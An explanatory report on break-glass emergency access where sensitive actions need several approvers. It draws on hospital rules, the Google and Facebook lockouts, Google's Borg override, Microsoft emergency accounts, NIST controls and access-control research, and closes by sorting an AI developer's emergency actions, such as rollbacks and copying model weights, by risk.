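# Break-Glass Emergency Access and Its Abuse Where Sensitive Actions Need Several Approvers

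## What is break-glass access, and why do two-person rules have exceptions?

Break-glass access is an emergency procedure that lets a person bypass a computer system's normal approval or access rules, leaving a record that someone else reviews later. Hospitals use it to let a doctor open the chart of an unconscious patient she has never treated. Companies that run large online services use it to let an engineer repair a failure at three in the morning. An organisation's emergency path is the set of accounts, credentials, software flags and rules that people use for this access.

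Some organisations require multi-party authorization for sensitive actions, meaning that an action runs only after at least one person other than the requester approves it. When the requester and one approver are enough, this is a two-person rule. For instance, an engineer who wants to delete a customer database must file a request, and the deletion runs only after a colleague has read and approved it.

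*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, explains why a second person should approve sensitive actions. A colleague catches typing errors and accidental breaches of policy. An employee with bad intentions risks being noticed, and an outside attacker has to compromise another person or get a harmful change past a reviewer. The recorded approvals also help investigators later. These benefits assume that the approver can refuse, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that an engineer always will when the request comes from a manager or someone standing over their desk.

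Two-person rules protect against insiders, who are employees, contractors or executives with legitimate access. The term also covers outsiders using an insider's credentials, because a stolen login carries the same permissions. Insiders are most dangerous when they have standing access, meaning a permission that is always active, rather than one an administrator grants for a task and then removes. A thief who steals the login of someone with standing access can use it at any time.

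For AI developers, the asset that most needs this protection is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, and the developer cannot take the copy back. That is a strong reason not to let anyone copy weights on their own. But when a model turns out to be faulty, developers may have only a few minutes to roll the live service back to an earlier version or take the model out of service altogether. AI developers publish little about how they reconcile tight control with fast action, so most of the evidence on emergency paths comes from organisations that have run them for longer.

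### From fire alarms to hospital records

The name comes from fire alarms that tell the user to break the glass in an emergency. The comparison fits because the glass prevents idle or accidental use and shows afterward that someone pulled the alarm, but it doesn't stop anyone determined to pull it. Barrett and colleagues use the term strictly, for a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. In medicine, it usually refers to a milder mechanism, in which the system keeps running but lifts a restriction for a user who gives a reason.

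US health-privacy law has required such an arrangement since 2003. Under 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii), published in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, hospitals and others that hold electronic health records must establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The regulation labels this "Required". Automatic logoff and the encryption of stored records, in the same list, are only "Addressable", which lets an organisation document why a measure does not suit it and use an alternative. So a US hospital has more latitude over encrypting its records than over providing emergency access to them. The next paragraph of the regulation requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in the same systems, but leaves the method to the hospital. Neither paragraph specifies who decides that there is an emergency.

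The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from American, European and Japanese trade associations of medical equipment makers, proposed a simple way for operators to get into scanners and medical information systems when normal authentication fails or cannot be completed.

Hospitals have since used the same idea to protect privacy. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a hospital that had to comply with legislation on genetic information. The hospital gave access to a defined group of professionals. The system warns anyone else that they are not authorized, but they can go ahead in an emergency, knowing that they will have to justify themselves and face the consequences. The American Medical Association describes a similar feature in commercial health-record software. The user enters extra authentication information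 and documents a specific reason before opening a restricted chart, and security or compliance staff track each access. One reason for the feature is that many health-care workers are patients of their own employer.

In these hospital examples, clinicians gain access on their own statement, without advance approval, and any review by a second person comes afterwards. Hospitals therefore have long experience with self-declared emergencies and later review, but they are a less direct guide to what happens when an organisation suspends a two-person rule.

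### Absent approvers and broken systems

A two-person rule can block legitimate work when no authorized approver can be reached in time or when the approval system itself has failed.

How often a request stalls because too few approvers can be reached depends on the size of the approver pool and on the quorum, the number of approvals required. Suppose the pool has three people, and each has an 80 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, a request stalls only when all three fail to answer, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the quorum is two, the request stalls when at least two fail to answer, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. In this invented example, requiring a second approval makes a stall thirteen times as likely. A larger pool makes stalls less likely, but it also gives an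 attacker more people to trick or recruit.

The weak point is the assumption that approvers become unavailable independently of one another. Approvers share a chat service, a login system and often a time zone, so an outage that creates an emergency can also make them all unreachable.

A two-person rule also needs an exception for when the authorization system itself fails. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that begins wrongly denying access on a large scale, perhaps because of a bad update. The engineers who could correct the update need access from the same system they have to fix. Even if every approver is willing, their approval has no effect because the software that should act on it isn't working, so someone has to bypass that software.

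Two well-documented lockouts show how this plays out.

### The safe that engineers drilled open

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which contains the chapter by Barrett and colleagues, begins with an outage at Google. Employees used an internal password manager to store and share passwords for outside services. One entry was the WiFi password for the buses that run between Google's campuses in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 27 September 2012 the transport team emailed thousands of employees that this password had changed, and a great many of them went to look it up.

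Google's developers had built the service years earlier for a small group of system administrators. Its main copy stopped responding under the load, and the backup failed the same way when the traffic moved to it. The on-call engineer who received the alert had no experience of the service failing, because it had run for five years without an outage and Google supported it only on a best-effort basis.

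The engineer tried to restart it. Readers on Hacker News, a technology forum, quote and discuss the book's account of what happened next. A restart needed a smart card for a hardware security module, a device that guards cryptographic keys, and the cards were in safes. According to commenters, the combination was in the password manager that had just gone down. A colleague in California happened to have memorised the combination of the safe there, but the card from it produced an error. Engineers in Australia then spent an hour opening their own safe with a power drill, and their cards produced the same error. The team took another hour to realise that a green light on the card reader did not mean that the card was in correctly.

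Google's employees could not get their shared passwords, and the engineers could not get what they needed to restore them, for at least the two hours that the drilling and the misread light took. One commenter points out that the drill was unnecessary, since better instructions for the card reader would have ended the outage sooner. Another replies that getting the same error from a second set of cards helped to rule out a damaged card in California. Both are probably right. Much of the delay came from a procedure that nobody had practised, though the circular dependency between the safe and the password manager is the more memorable part of the story.

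### Facebook's six hours

On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally cut itself, Instagram and WhatsApp off from the internet. Santosh Janardhan, its vice president of infrastructure, explained the next day that someone had issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the available capacity of the company's backbone, the private fibre network that links its data centres (Facebook, 2021). The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

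A second failure followed within minutes. Facebook's smaller facilities run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet when they cannot contact the data centres, because that normally means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

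Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe the Facebook outage as seen from Cloudflare, which operates a large public DNS service. They recorded a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped resolving at around 15:50 and came back at 21:20, five and a half hours later. In the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, Meta engineer Richard (2022) says the whole outage lasted about six hours.

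For most of that time Facebook's engineers could not reach their data centres. The normal route ran over the failed network, and the out-of-band network, a separate connection for use when the main one fails, was also down. The loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff had no company email and that digital badges no longer opened office doors. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all.

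In Janardhan's milder account, Facebook sent engineers to the sites, but activating the secure access procedures took extra time because the buildings are hard to enter by design and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. He does not say how much of the six hours this delay took up.

Once the backbone was up, the remaining danger was a surge. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and reversing those all at once could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. The restart went well, which Janardhan credits to "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a data centre or a whole region offline on purpose. The drills had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

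In both lockouts, a security measure that worked as intended kept responders from making the repair. At Google it was a locked safe, and at Facebook it was a hardened router. The tools for getting past these measures had failed in the same outage. Neither lockout came from a missing approver, since Google had willing engineers on at least two continents and Facebook could send people to its buildings.

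### The same path for an honest and a dishonest user

Google's guidance on recovering from failures advises making the emergency path depend on as little as possible. Emergency credentials cannot come from the company's usual single sign-on service, because that may be what has failed. Credentials that expire quickly are normally good practice, but in a long outage they become a "time bomb", so the organisation has to issue ones that will outlast any outage it anticipates and accept the extra risk. An emergency credential that stays valid for weeks is very close to standing access.

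The guidance also warns against accounts that bypass the mechanism for cancelling credentials, such as those that give senior employees direct access. These accounts are very attractive to attackers, and compromising one could make every other cancellation useless. The temptation to create them is understandable, since executives often have the best claim to act in a crisis.

Janardhan thinks much better day-to-day security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That trade is defensible for a social network, where a six-hour outage is expensive but temporary. It is harder to defend when a faulty system keeps doing harm while engineers try to get access to it.

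Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which a faulty configuration change took down internal applications along with public services. Some on-call engineers believed the corporate network had failed, so they moved to secure "panic rooms" with backup access to the live systems. An attacker with only a stolen password couldn't use this access, but a malicious employee who is allowed into the room could use it as easily as an honest one.

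Any break-glass path that always works for an honest responder also works for a dishonest one, because an engineer and a thief can both enter "production outage" as the reason. A second signature, a waiting period or an automatic check that an outage exists could each stop the thief, but could also block the engineer during a real emergency. Most organisations accept the risk because they expect to use the access record to catch the thief afterwards. With model weights, the record may identify the person who copied them, but by then the copy is out of the developer's reach.

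## How does a break-glass procedure work, step by step?

Suppose an online shop's payment service fails at three in the morning. The engineer on call finds the cause, a faulty configuration file, and knows how to restore the old one. Her company requires a colleague to approve the change, but no colleague is answering. A complete break-glass procedure for this situation has nine steps. The last three come after the service is running again, when a tired team is most likely to skip them.

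### One use from start to finish

The trigger should be a condition the company wrote down beforehand, such as two unanswered pages in ten minutes or an approval system that returns errors. Without a written condition, engineers will use the emergency path whenever approval is slow, and reviewers will have no standard to judge them by.

Next she has to prove who she is in a way that still works during the outage. Microsoft advises organisations to give emergency accounts a different sign-in method from everyday administrator accounts, for instance a hardware security key where administrators normally use a phone app. If the emergency route shares a dependency with the normal one, both can fail together, as Google's safe and password manager did in 2012. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes traditional solutions as keeping the details of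 an emergency account on paper, for instance in a glass cabinet. Paper survives most outages, but if several people share the account, the log does not show which of them used it.

The employee requesting access then gives a reason. Barrett and colleagues prefer a reference to a bug, ticket or customer case over free text, because a program can check a reference. If an employee opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, software can confirm that the case belongs to that customer. For access to its more sensitive services, Google requires a justification that refers to an ongoing production emergency. Even a false reason is useful, because a reviewer can try to disprove it weeks later instead of guessing at the employee's motives.

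The engineer needs to replace one file, so her access should let her do that and little else. For emergency rollbacks where nobody can predict the exact commands, Barrett and colleagues suggest limits such as letting an administrator connect only to the relevant machines, from a computer with no internet access, with fuller logging than usual. Without such limits, the damage can outlast the emergency. Google warns that someone with a general command line on a live service could copy out credentials and use them to keep access to it.

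As soon as she gets in, an alert should go to people who are not working on the repair. Otherwise an intruder can carry on undisturbed until the next scheduled review. Even an automatic alert may be delayed. Under Microsoft's instructions, the organisation sets up a search of its sign-in records that raises an alarm at the first use of an emergency account, and chooses how often the search runs. If it runs hourly, a thief may have most of an hour before the alarm.

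The log should record each action she takes and be stored where she cannot alter it. Barrett and colleagues want specific entries, such as the exact command or a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the file she installed. If an entry shows only that she opened a session, a reviewer can't tell a repair from a theft.

Her access should then expire automatically. Google's temporary grants typically last less than a day. If someone has to end the access by hand, people who have been up since three may forget, and it becomes standing access.

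Ending the session isn't enough if the engineer has seen a password, because she could use it again. Someone has to change it and lock the new one away. Brucker and Petritsch include this cleanup among their four steps for emergency accounts, along with creating the accounts in advance, distributing them and monitoring their use. Skipping it can also hurt honest users. If the credential works only once, the next engineer to open the safe will find one that no longer works.

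Finally, someone other than the engineer closes the case. Microsoft tells organisations to classify each use as a planned drill, misuse, or a real emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, and then to check whether the logged actions were what the situation required. The file she installed also still needs approval. If nobody closes the case, an unreviewed change can stay in service for months because it works.

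The steps that help most against a first theft are proof of identity, which keeps strangers out, and a narrow scope, which keeps valuable things out of reach. Expiring the access and changing the password mainly prevent a second use.

### Google's override for unreviewed code

Google describes one emergency path in unusual detail, and this account follows that description, last updated in May 2024. The company runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines in its data centres. A check called Binary Authorization for Borg determines whether a program may start.

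Each service has an identity, which its programs use to reach databases and other services. Before Borg starts a program under that identity, its central controller checks with Binary Authorization for Borg, which compares the program with a policy that the service's owners have written. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code. The code must be in the company's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it, and the program's settings must have gone through the same process. If the program passes, the controller issues the cryptographic credentials that prove its identity. If it fails, Borg does not start it, even when the person asking has permission to run the service. In effect this is a two-person rule, since an employee acting alone cannot run her own code against users' data.

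In an emergency, a developer can override the check with a flag. Google allows this because restoring a service may require code that nobody has had time to review, and because the checking system could itself fail and block deployments. The developer has to submit a justification, which the software logs along with the details of the job and a reference to a snapshot of the code. The software also notifies the team that owns the service's identity, who know whether their service was really down, and Google's central security team, who can better see whether similar overrides are happening elsewhere in the company.

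The snapshot is the best part of the design because it lets a reviewer read the program that ran, which is much better evidence than a note that someone logged in. Google's default policy keeps readable source code for at least 18 months, even if the developer never submits it to the repository, so an investigation can start long after the event. An insider could still make the snapshot less useful by deploying a program that accepts further commands while it runs.

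Binary Authorization for Borg also checks at least once a day for jobs that do not comply with their current policy, including those started through the emergency procedure. It notifies the service's owners so that they can deal with the risk, but it does not stop the job. Stopping it automatically could restart the outage, because the unreviewed program may be the only thing keeping the service up. However, the exception has no expiry time, so an unreviewed program can keep running for as long as the owners put off dealing with it.

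The developer adds the flag to an ordinary deployment under her own name, so nobody has to give her a password that must be changed afterwards. The flag is useful only while her login and Borg are both working. For lockouts, Google keeps a set of keys for SSH, the standard tool for opening a command line on a remote machine. It stores these keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of any session that uses them. This is the only case in which Google lets one person open a command line on a production machine without someone else's authorization.

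Google requires another person's approval for its most security-critical services, such as identity infrastructure, even in an emergency, with an exception for lockouts. Google also says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to some work, notably the iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses alternative controls for that work.

### Google's four guidelines

Barrett and colleagues give four guidelines for any mechanism that bypasses the authorization system.

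They would generally restrict emergency access to the site reliability engineers, the team responsible for keeping the service running. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the access and the number of credentials worth stealing. The people with access are then also the ones who know the system best, which helps with repairs but makes a thief among them more dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues would also restrict break-glass access to particular places when it replaces zero trust networking. Under zero trust, the system decides each request from the user's and device's credentials, and gives no extra access to connections from inside the company's network. If the software that makes those decisions fails, Google falls back on panic rooms, whose physical access controls make up for the greater trust it places in their network connections. They note the irony that the fallback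 for distrusting network location is to trust it. The substitution is sound as long as the physical controls keep working during the outage, which Facebook's badge-operated doors reportedly did not in 2021.

The other two guidelines are to monitor every use closely and to have the teams responsible for production test the mechanism regularly. Testing is probably the easiest for organisations to neglect, because an untested mechanism looks the same as a working one until someone needs it.

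Tests of emergency accounts can look like attacks, so Microsoft advises organisations to tell their security-monitoring staff when one is under way. An insider who knows the date could use the test as cover, unless someone compares the log with what the testers planned to do.

### Microsoft's permanent emergency accounts

Google's flag makes an exception to a rule for one deployment. Many organisations instead keep a powerful account in reserve. Microsoft's current guidance for Entra ID, which manages logins to its cloud products, gives standard instructions for doing this.

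Microsoft lists several situations that could lock out every administrator. An organisation's login provider might fail, or a mobile network outage might stop the calls and text messages that administrators use to confirm their identity. The last person with top-level access might leave. Approval rules can also cause a lockout if all administrators must activate their roles before using them and each activation needs approval. If the organisation has not named any approvers, the job falls by default to administrators whose roles are already active. If there are none, nobody can approve an activation, and every administrator is locked out.

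To prevent this, Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in its cloud and do not depend on the organisation's other login systems. Each should permanently hold the Global Administrator role, which carries high privileges across the system. The accounts' credentials must not expire, and automated clean-ups of unused accounts must skip these accounts.

Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials for emergency accounts in secure, fireproof safes in separate locations. By default, the accounts belong to no individual, and several administrators can get the credentials. Organisations can instead give each administrator a personal emergency account, which Microsoft says promotes accountability and works from remote locations. Personal accounts make the log more useful, but they also give each administrator permanent emergency access.

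Organisations use Conditional Access policies to set conditions for signing in, such as using a company-managed device. Microsoft tells them to exclude emergency accounts from any such policy that blocks or restricts sign-in, because a faulty policy may have caused the emergency. The accounts must still meet Microsoft's mandatory multifactor authentication requirement, using either a passkey, which can be stored on a hardware security key, or a digital certificate. Neither method relies on a phone call or text message. Microsoft also tells organisations to restrict use of the accounts to designated secure workstations.

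Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* instead recommends strong random passwords, kept in separate places that staff can open only with multi-person authorization. It would also exempt at least one account from all Conditional Access policies and from multifactor authentication. A hardware key protects better against theft, because a password can be copied and used from anywhere while nothing is missing from the safe. But requiring several people to open the safe, which the Entra page does not do, is a real obstacle for a lone insider. An organisation could combine the two by putting a hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open.

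Unlike the access granted in the engineer's nine steps, these accounts have almost no limit on scope and no expiry, so their security depends on the safe, the alert and the review. Microsoft asks for an alert on every sign-in and a drill at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. In the drill, the organisation updates the list of authorized people and confirms that the accounts can sign in and perform administrative tasks. It also checks that nobody has registered a personal phone to the accounts, and that any shared device for confirming identity can connect through two networks that would not fail together. Microsoft also advises changing the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

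### Expiry times in US standards

Permanent accounts seem to contradict the principle that emergency access should expire. The US standards agency NIST resolves this with a distinction in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards that many other US rules draw on. Two entries in the catalogue deal directly with break-glass access.

AC-3(10) calls for "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" under conditions, and by roles, that the organisation defines. NIST's discussion of the control gives two examples of suitable conditions, a threat to human life and events that threaten the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions, but little other guidance. An organisation that lets any manager override any control whenever revenue is at risk could argue that it complies, provided it keeps an audit record.

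NIST control AC-2(2) requires a system to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period, rather than when it is convenient for the administrator. NIST describes temporary accounts as part of normal account procedures, for short-term needs that are not urgent. Organisations create emergency accounts in a crisis and may bypass normal authorization to do so.

NIST distinguishes both types from accounts of last resort, which people rarely use but may need when, for example, the network is down. These accounts stay available and have no automatic end date. Microsoft's permanent administrator accounts fit that description, so an organisation can keep the credentials for two of them in a safe and still comply with AC-2(2). The most powerful emergency accounts can therefore fall outside the control that requires emergency accounts to expire.

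NIST leaves the length of the period blank, but several US bodies have filled it in:

- The manual for defence contractors, which chaffin reproduces in *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, disables the accounts after no more than 72 hours.
- The FBI's policy for criminal-justice information also sets 72 hours, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2)—Account Management (2)*.
- A Defense Department requirement for operating systems, *SRG-OS-000123-GPOS-00064*, removes or disables them "after the crisis is resolved or 72 hours".
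- An earlier rule for the most sensitive tier of cloud services used by federal agencies set 24 hours from last use, as Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* records.

The 24-hour clock restarts at every use, so an intruder who signs in once a day could keep the account alive indefinitely, even though this rule looks the strictest. Under a three-day limit counted from the account's creation, the account would expire whatever the intruder did. The operating-system requirement has a different weakness. Software cannot easily tell when a crisis is over, so in practice the account probably stays open until the 72-hour limit.

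FedRAMP, the programme that authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, no longer sets this period. Its *Access Control (AC)*, which reproduces NIST's catalogue as of May 2026, includes AC-2(2) in the two more demanding of its three sets of requirements and lets the organisation choose the period. None of the three includes AC-3(10), so a cloud provider can meet FedRAMP's access requirements without any audited override, although a US hospital must by law have a procedure for emergency access to its records.

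Even a strict 72-hour limit on emergency access mostly protects against someone forgetting to revoke it. Three days is ample time to misuse an account, and the limit makes little difference for anything a person can copy in an hour.

NIST also has a control for two-person rules, AC-3(2), and has changed its advice on applying it in emergencies. The older text stated that organisations do not require dual authorization when an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety. NIST now tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases, so they may still insist on two people.

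### Writing the exception as a rule

It is easy to spell out a phrase such as "under defined conditions" in a policy, but harder to state the conditions precisely enough for software to apply them. Researchers have worked on this problem for years, mainly for hospitals.

Brucker and Petritsch, who worked at the software company SAP, observe that most break-glass solutions give the user a second, more powerful account. This account grants all its permissions at once and makes it hard to analyse in advance what the security rules permit. They propose keeping the user's ordinary account and adding fallback policies to the normal policy.

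In their model a policy takes a request, meaning a person, an action, a resource and the circumstances, and returns either "allow" or "deny". They write the normal policy as p_reg. One policy refines another, written p ⊑ p′, if p′ allows everything that p allows. An emergency level is then any policy ℓ, other than the normal one, for which

p_reg ⊑ ℓ.

So an emergency level allows everything that the normal policy allows and something more. It can never take a permission away. Levels can be active or inactive, and a separate policy names the people who may switch them on and off. For a request r, the software grants an override when

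p_reg(r) = deny, and ℓ(r) = allow for at least one active level ℓ.

The software checks the active policies in order, from the normal one to the most permissive, and stops at the first that allows the request. If none does, it denies the request. A user therefore gets an exception close to the normal rules when that is enough, even if a much more permissive level is also active. The system can also ask the user to confirm that she wants to override the normal policy's denial.

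Each level can carry obligations, which are duties attached to the permission, such as logging in more detail or notifying an administrator. The software component that guards the resource must make sure the system fulfils them.

In one example, only the owner of a medical record may normally update or delete it. An emergency permission lets every user read any record, so that anyone can check a patient's medication. If the emergency level with that permission is active and a nurse asks to read a stranger's record, the normal policy denies the request but the emergency level allows it. The system then grants the request, along with any obligations the level carries. If the nurse tries to delete the record, the system refuses, because the emergency permission covers only reading. A powerful emergency account would probably have let her both read and delete it.

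In this model, two active levels can be equally close to the normal policy and both allow the same request, but carry different obligations. The obligations that apply then depend on how the programmers ordered the levels. This matters for accountability because the same access could produce a detailed log on one system and a sparse one on another.

A larger limitation is that all of this works only while the software that evaluates the policies is running. The model suits a hospital where the rules don't cover a patient's needs, but engineers whose authorization system has crashed still need a key in a safe.

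### When the software does not know if there is an emergency

Someone or something has to decide that an emergency level should apply. In their paper on *Rumpole*, a language for writing break-glass rules, Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) object that earlier languages either list the exceptional situations in advance, which nobody can do completely, or give chosen people unlimited overrides. They also object that these languages treat missing evidence of an emergency as proof that there is none.

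If an outage also takes down the monitoring system, the system reports no emergency, and a rule that relies on it will refuse the engineer access just when she needs it. The policy language Rumpole lets a policy distinguish four findings: evidence of an emergency, evidence against one, no evidence, and contradictory evidence. An organisation might grant access in the first case, refuse it in the second, and grant it in the last two with heavier obligations and a louder alert. Rumpole does not determine which response is right, so the organisation must decide in advance what to do when evidence is missing or contradictory.

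In Rumpole, the user has to accept a set of obligations before the override goes through. *Rumpole*, Marinovic's thesis on the model, describes the aim as letting people take responsibility for their actions in a controlled way. Some obligations, such as writing a report by the next day, are promises about the future. Software can record that someone accepted such an obligation and later check whether she kept it, but it can't know whether she will when it grants the access. A person who plans to resign or disappear after copying a file loses nothing by accepting.

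### One request worked through

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a hospital system with stricter rules for both the evidence a doctor must provide and the records she may open. Patients decide which professionals may see which parts of their records. An emergency request overrides those decisions, but the doctor must submit measurements from the patient, and the system determines from them which parts of the record she may see.

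For example, an unconscious man might arrive at an emergency department with dangerously low blood oxygen. The threshold and labels in this example are invented, but the steps come from the framework.

1. The doctor signs in with her professional credentials. Medical devices send the man's readings, including blood oxygen at 82 percent, and a biometric scan identifies him. The request contains her identity, his identity, the readings and the time. It does not name any record.
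2. The system tests the readings against a fixed rule for each type of emergency. The rule for hypoxia, or lack of oxygen, might be a reading below 90 percent. It is met, and no other rule is, so the set of active emergencies is {hypoxia}.
3. A table that the hospital's policy has fixed in advance links each emergency to the labels on past episodes of care. Suppose that it links hypoxia to {lung disease, heart disease, allergy}. Those three labels become the scope of the request.
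4. The system sends the scope, the two identities, the type of emergency, the time and a hash of the readings to an outside authority. If the authority accepts the request, it issues a signed token that ties the scope to this doctor and this patient for a limited period.
5. The record system retrieves only those episodes that carry at least one of the three labels, and logs the use of the token. The doctor gets a brief with the man's asthma and his penicillin allergy. An episode of psychiatric care stays closed, unless somebody also gave it one of the three labels.

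Muslim and Grégoire simulated this with artificial records. From a record of 500 elements, the system disclosed 100 (20 percent) for hypoxia. Across conditions, the share ranged from 7 percent for hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, to 22 percent for trauma. For a record of 1,000 elements, the range was 4.5 percent to about 15 percent. These figures show that the filter works as designed, but they depend on how the simulation assigned the labels. They do not show whether a doctor would have had the information she needed, which matters more in an emergency. A wrong or missing label could hide a critical episode from her.

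The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the outside authority receives only a hash of the readings and cannot judge whether the patient is short of oxygen. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the stored readings, but it would not reveal that someone had clipped the sensor to a different patient. Still, a dishonest doctor would have to fake both a measurement and a biometric match, which is much harder than typing "emergency" into a box, and would get only part of the record.

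This precision requires more things to work. The request needs the sensors, the biometric match, the table of labels and a reply from the outside authority, and the doctor has no access until the token arrives. Google advises making emergency paths depend on as little as possible. A hospital that adopted the framework would probably want a cruder fallback for when the authority is unreachable, and anyone who wanted the whole record would then have a reason to use it.

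## Which emergency actions can be left to one person?

A break-glass procedure moves the second person's check from before an action to after it. This adds little risk if the reviewer can still reverse the action, but a lot if she can't. Dean Povey, an Australian computer scientist, based a theory of access control on this difference in 1999, and it is still a good starting point for deciding what one person may do alone.

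### Act first, check later

Povey complained that security systems account for the risk of letting someone in but rarely for the risk of keeping them out. He called his alternative "optimistic security" in the title of a workshop paper, *Optimistic Security*. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) then described a working version for Unix.

Suppose an employee with a deadline comes in early and can't print her proposal because someone has changed the printer's settings. No administrator is around, and she normally wouldn't be allowed to edit the settings file. But without access she will miss her deadline, and if she gets the settings wrong, the administrator can restore them later that morning.

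Povey sorts actions into three kinds: legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid outright; and questionable ones, which may be honest but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Ordinary systems block questionable actions. An optimistic system allows and logs them, and an administrator reverses any that turn out to be wrong. Povey assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need such actions, and that the administrator can repair the damage.

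Most of the theory depends on that last assumption, and Povey turns it into a rule. Before the system lets anyone run a questionable action, someone must have certified a compensating action, meaning an operation that returns the changed data to a valid state. The system also records each use in a log that nobody can rewrite, with enough detail to reconstruct and reverse the action. An AI developer's rollback fits this rule if engineers have already tested both the switch to the old model and the switch back.

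Povey would not apply the approach everywhere. In accounting, he thinks the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, so a system should run only operations that keep the data valid. In time-critical work such as health care, he thinks it may matter more to let people act and fix any problems later.

Povey also acknowledges that reversing an action can't always repair the harm. A user might loosen the permissions on an important system file and then call it an accident. The administrator can tighten them again, but can't be sure what the user did while they were loose. Povey also found no clear way to reverse messages sent over a network. An AI model's answers are such messages, so withdrawing a faulty model prevents further harm but doesn't retract the answers users already have.

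### Why secrets are different

Povey's theory is about integrity, or keeping data correct. It extends a model by Clark and Wilson, who argued that commercial systems mainly need to protect integrity, whereas military systems aim to prevent disclosure.

His rules fail when the asset is a secret. They require a compensating action that repairs any data the user modified, but someone who copies a file modifies nothing, so the theft satisfies the rules without one. An administrator who checks the system afterwards will find every file in order, even though a copy has been taken.

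Hospitals let a single doctor open a stranger's chart in an emergency, even though she can't unlearn what she reads. They allow it because a refusal could lead to a death, and because one improper look usually exposes only one patient. So the fact that an action can't be undone isn't enough to rule out leaving it to one person. It also matters how much a single use can expose, and a leaked file of model weights exposes the whole model at once.

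Padayachee and Eloff (2012), in *Evaluating Usage Control Deterrents*, recommend the optimistic approach where openness and availability matter more than complete confidentiality. They had 14 computer-science students build a system that opens some data to all staff, requires them to promise not to distribute it, and reduces their access if they prove untrustworthy. About 85 percent of the students agreed that the risk of losing access might deter abuse, but 71 percent agreed that the break-glass feature was vulnerable to abuse. One recorded comment was that these mechanisms will not stop a user who has planned to steal data. The students were judging their own coursework, so their answers are weak evidence about employees, but losing access does not penalize someone who needs the file only once.

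Cryptography can at least make theft through emergency access hard to hide. Scafuro's *Break-glass Encryption* proposes a way to store encrypted files in the cloud so that the encryption can be broken exactly once, in an emergency. If the cloud company breaks it without permission, the owner can detect and prove it. This is better evidence than most logs provide, but it can't make the files secret again.

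Some rules should therefore hold in every emergency. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) separates core prohibitions, which prevent disaster and always apply, from ancillary ones, which only make it harder for an attacker to violate a core one. The system it describes enforces ancillary prohibitions only past a threshold that depends on factors such as history and trust. At an AI developer, "no copy of the weights leaves our control" would be a core prohibition, and "a colleague reviews each configuration change" would be ancillary on most systems.

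Barrett and colleagues reach a similar view from running services. In their example of how a company might classify access, nobody has permanent read access to highly sensitive data. For data classed as sensitive, they rate reading as medium to high risk and writing as medium. This may surprise engineers who worry most about changes because a bad change causes an obvious outage.

### Sorting an AI developer's emergency actions

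Besides reversibility, it matters whether an action raises or lowers the risk while it is in force. The following table sorts eight emergency actions by both criteria. A safety filter is software that blocks harmful requests or answers.

| Action | Reversible? | Effect on risk | Can one person do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving a model | Yes, apart from the lost service time | Lowers it | Yes |
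| Roll back to an earlier version | Yes | Usually lowers it | Yes, to versions approved in advance |
| Revoke a credential | Yes, by issuing a new one | Usually lowers it | Yes, up to a limit |
| Restart a model after a safety stop | The restart is, the answers sent since are not | Raises it if the fault remains | No |
| Deploy unreviewed code | The code is, what it read or sent is not | Raises it | Only where it cannot reach weights or user data |
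| Switch off a safety filter | The setting is, the answers sent meanwhile are not | Raises it | Rarely |
| Decrypt weights | Not once a person has a readable copy | Raises it | No, unless only a locked-down server can read them |
| Copy weights elsewhere | Not once they leave the developer's control | Raises it | No |

A rollback lowers the risk only if the older version is safer in the respect that matters. If the developer replaced that version because users had found a way around its safeguards, rolling back restores that weakness. A list of approved versions prevents this, provided someone removes versions that have become unsafe.

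Unreviewed code is the hardest case because an override flag like Google's covers programs with very different risks. A bad program on an AI developer's website can cause an hour of embarrassment, but one on a server with a model loaded might read the weights from memory. The developer therefore has good reason to treat machines that hold weights as Google treats its most security-critical services, and require a second approval even in an emergency.

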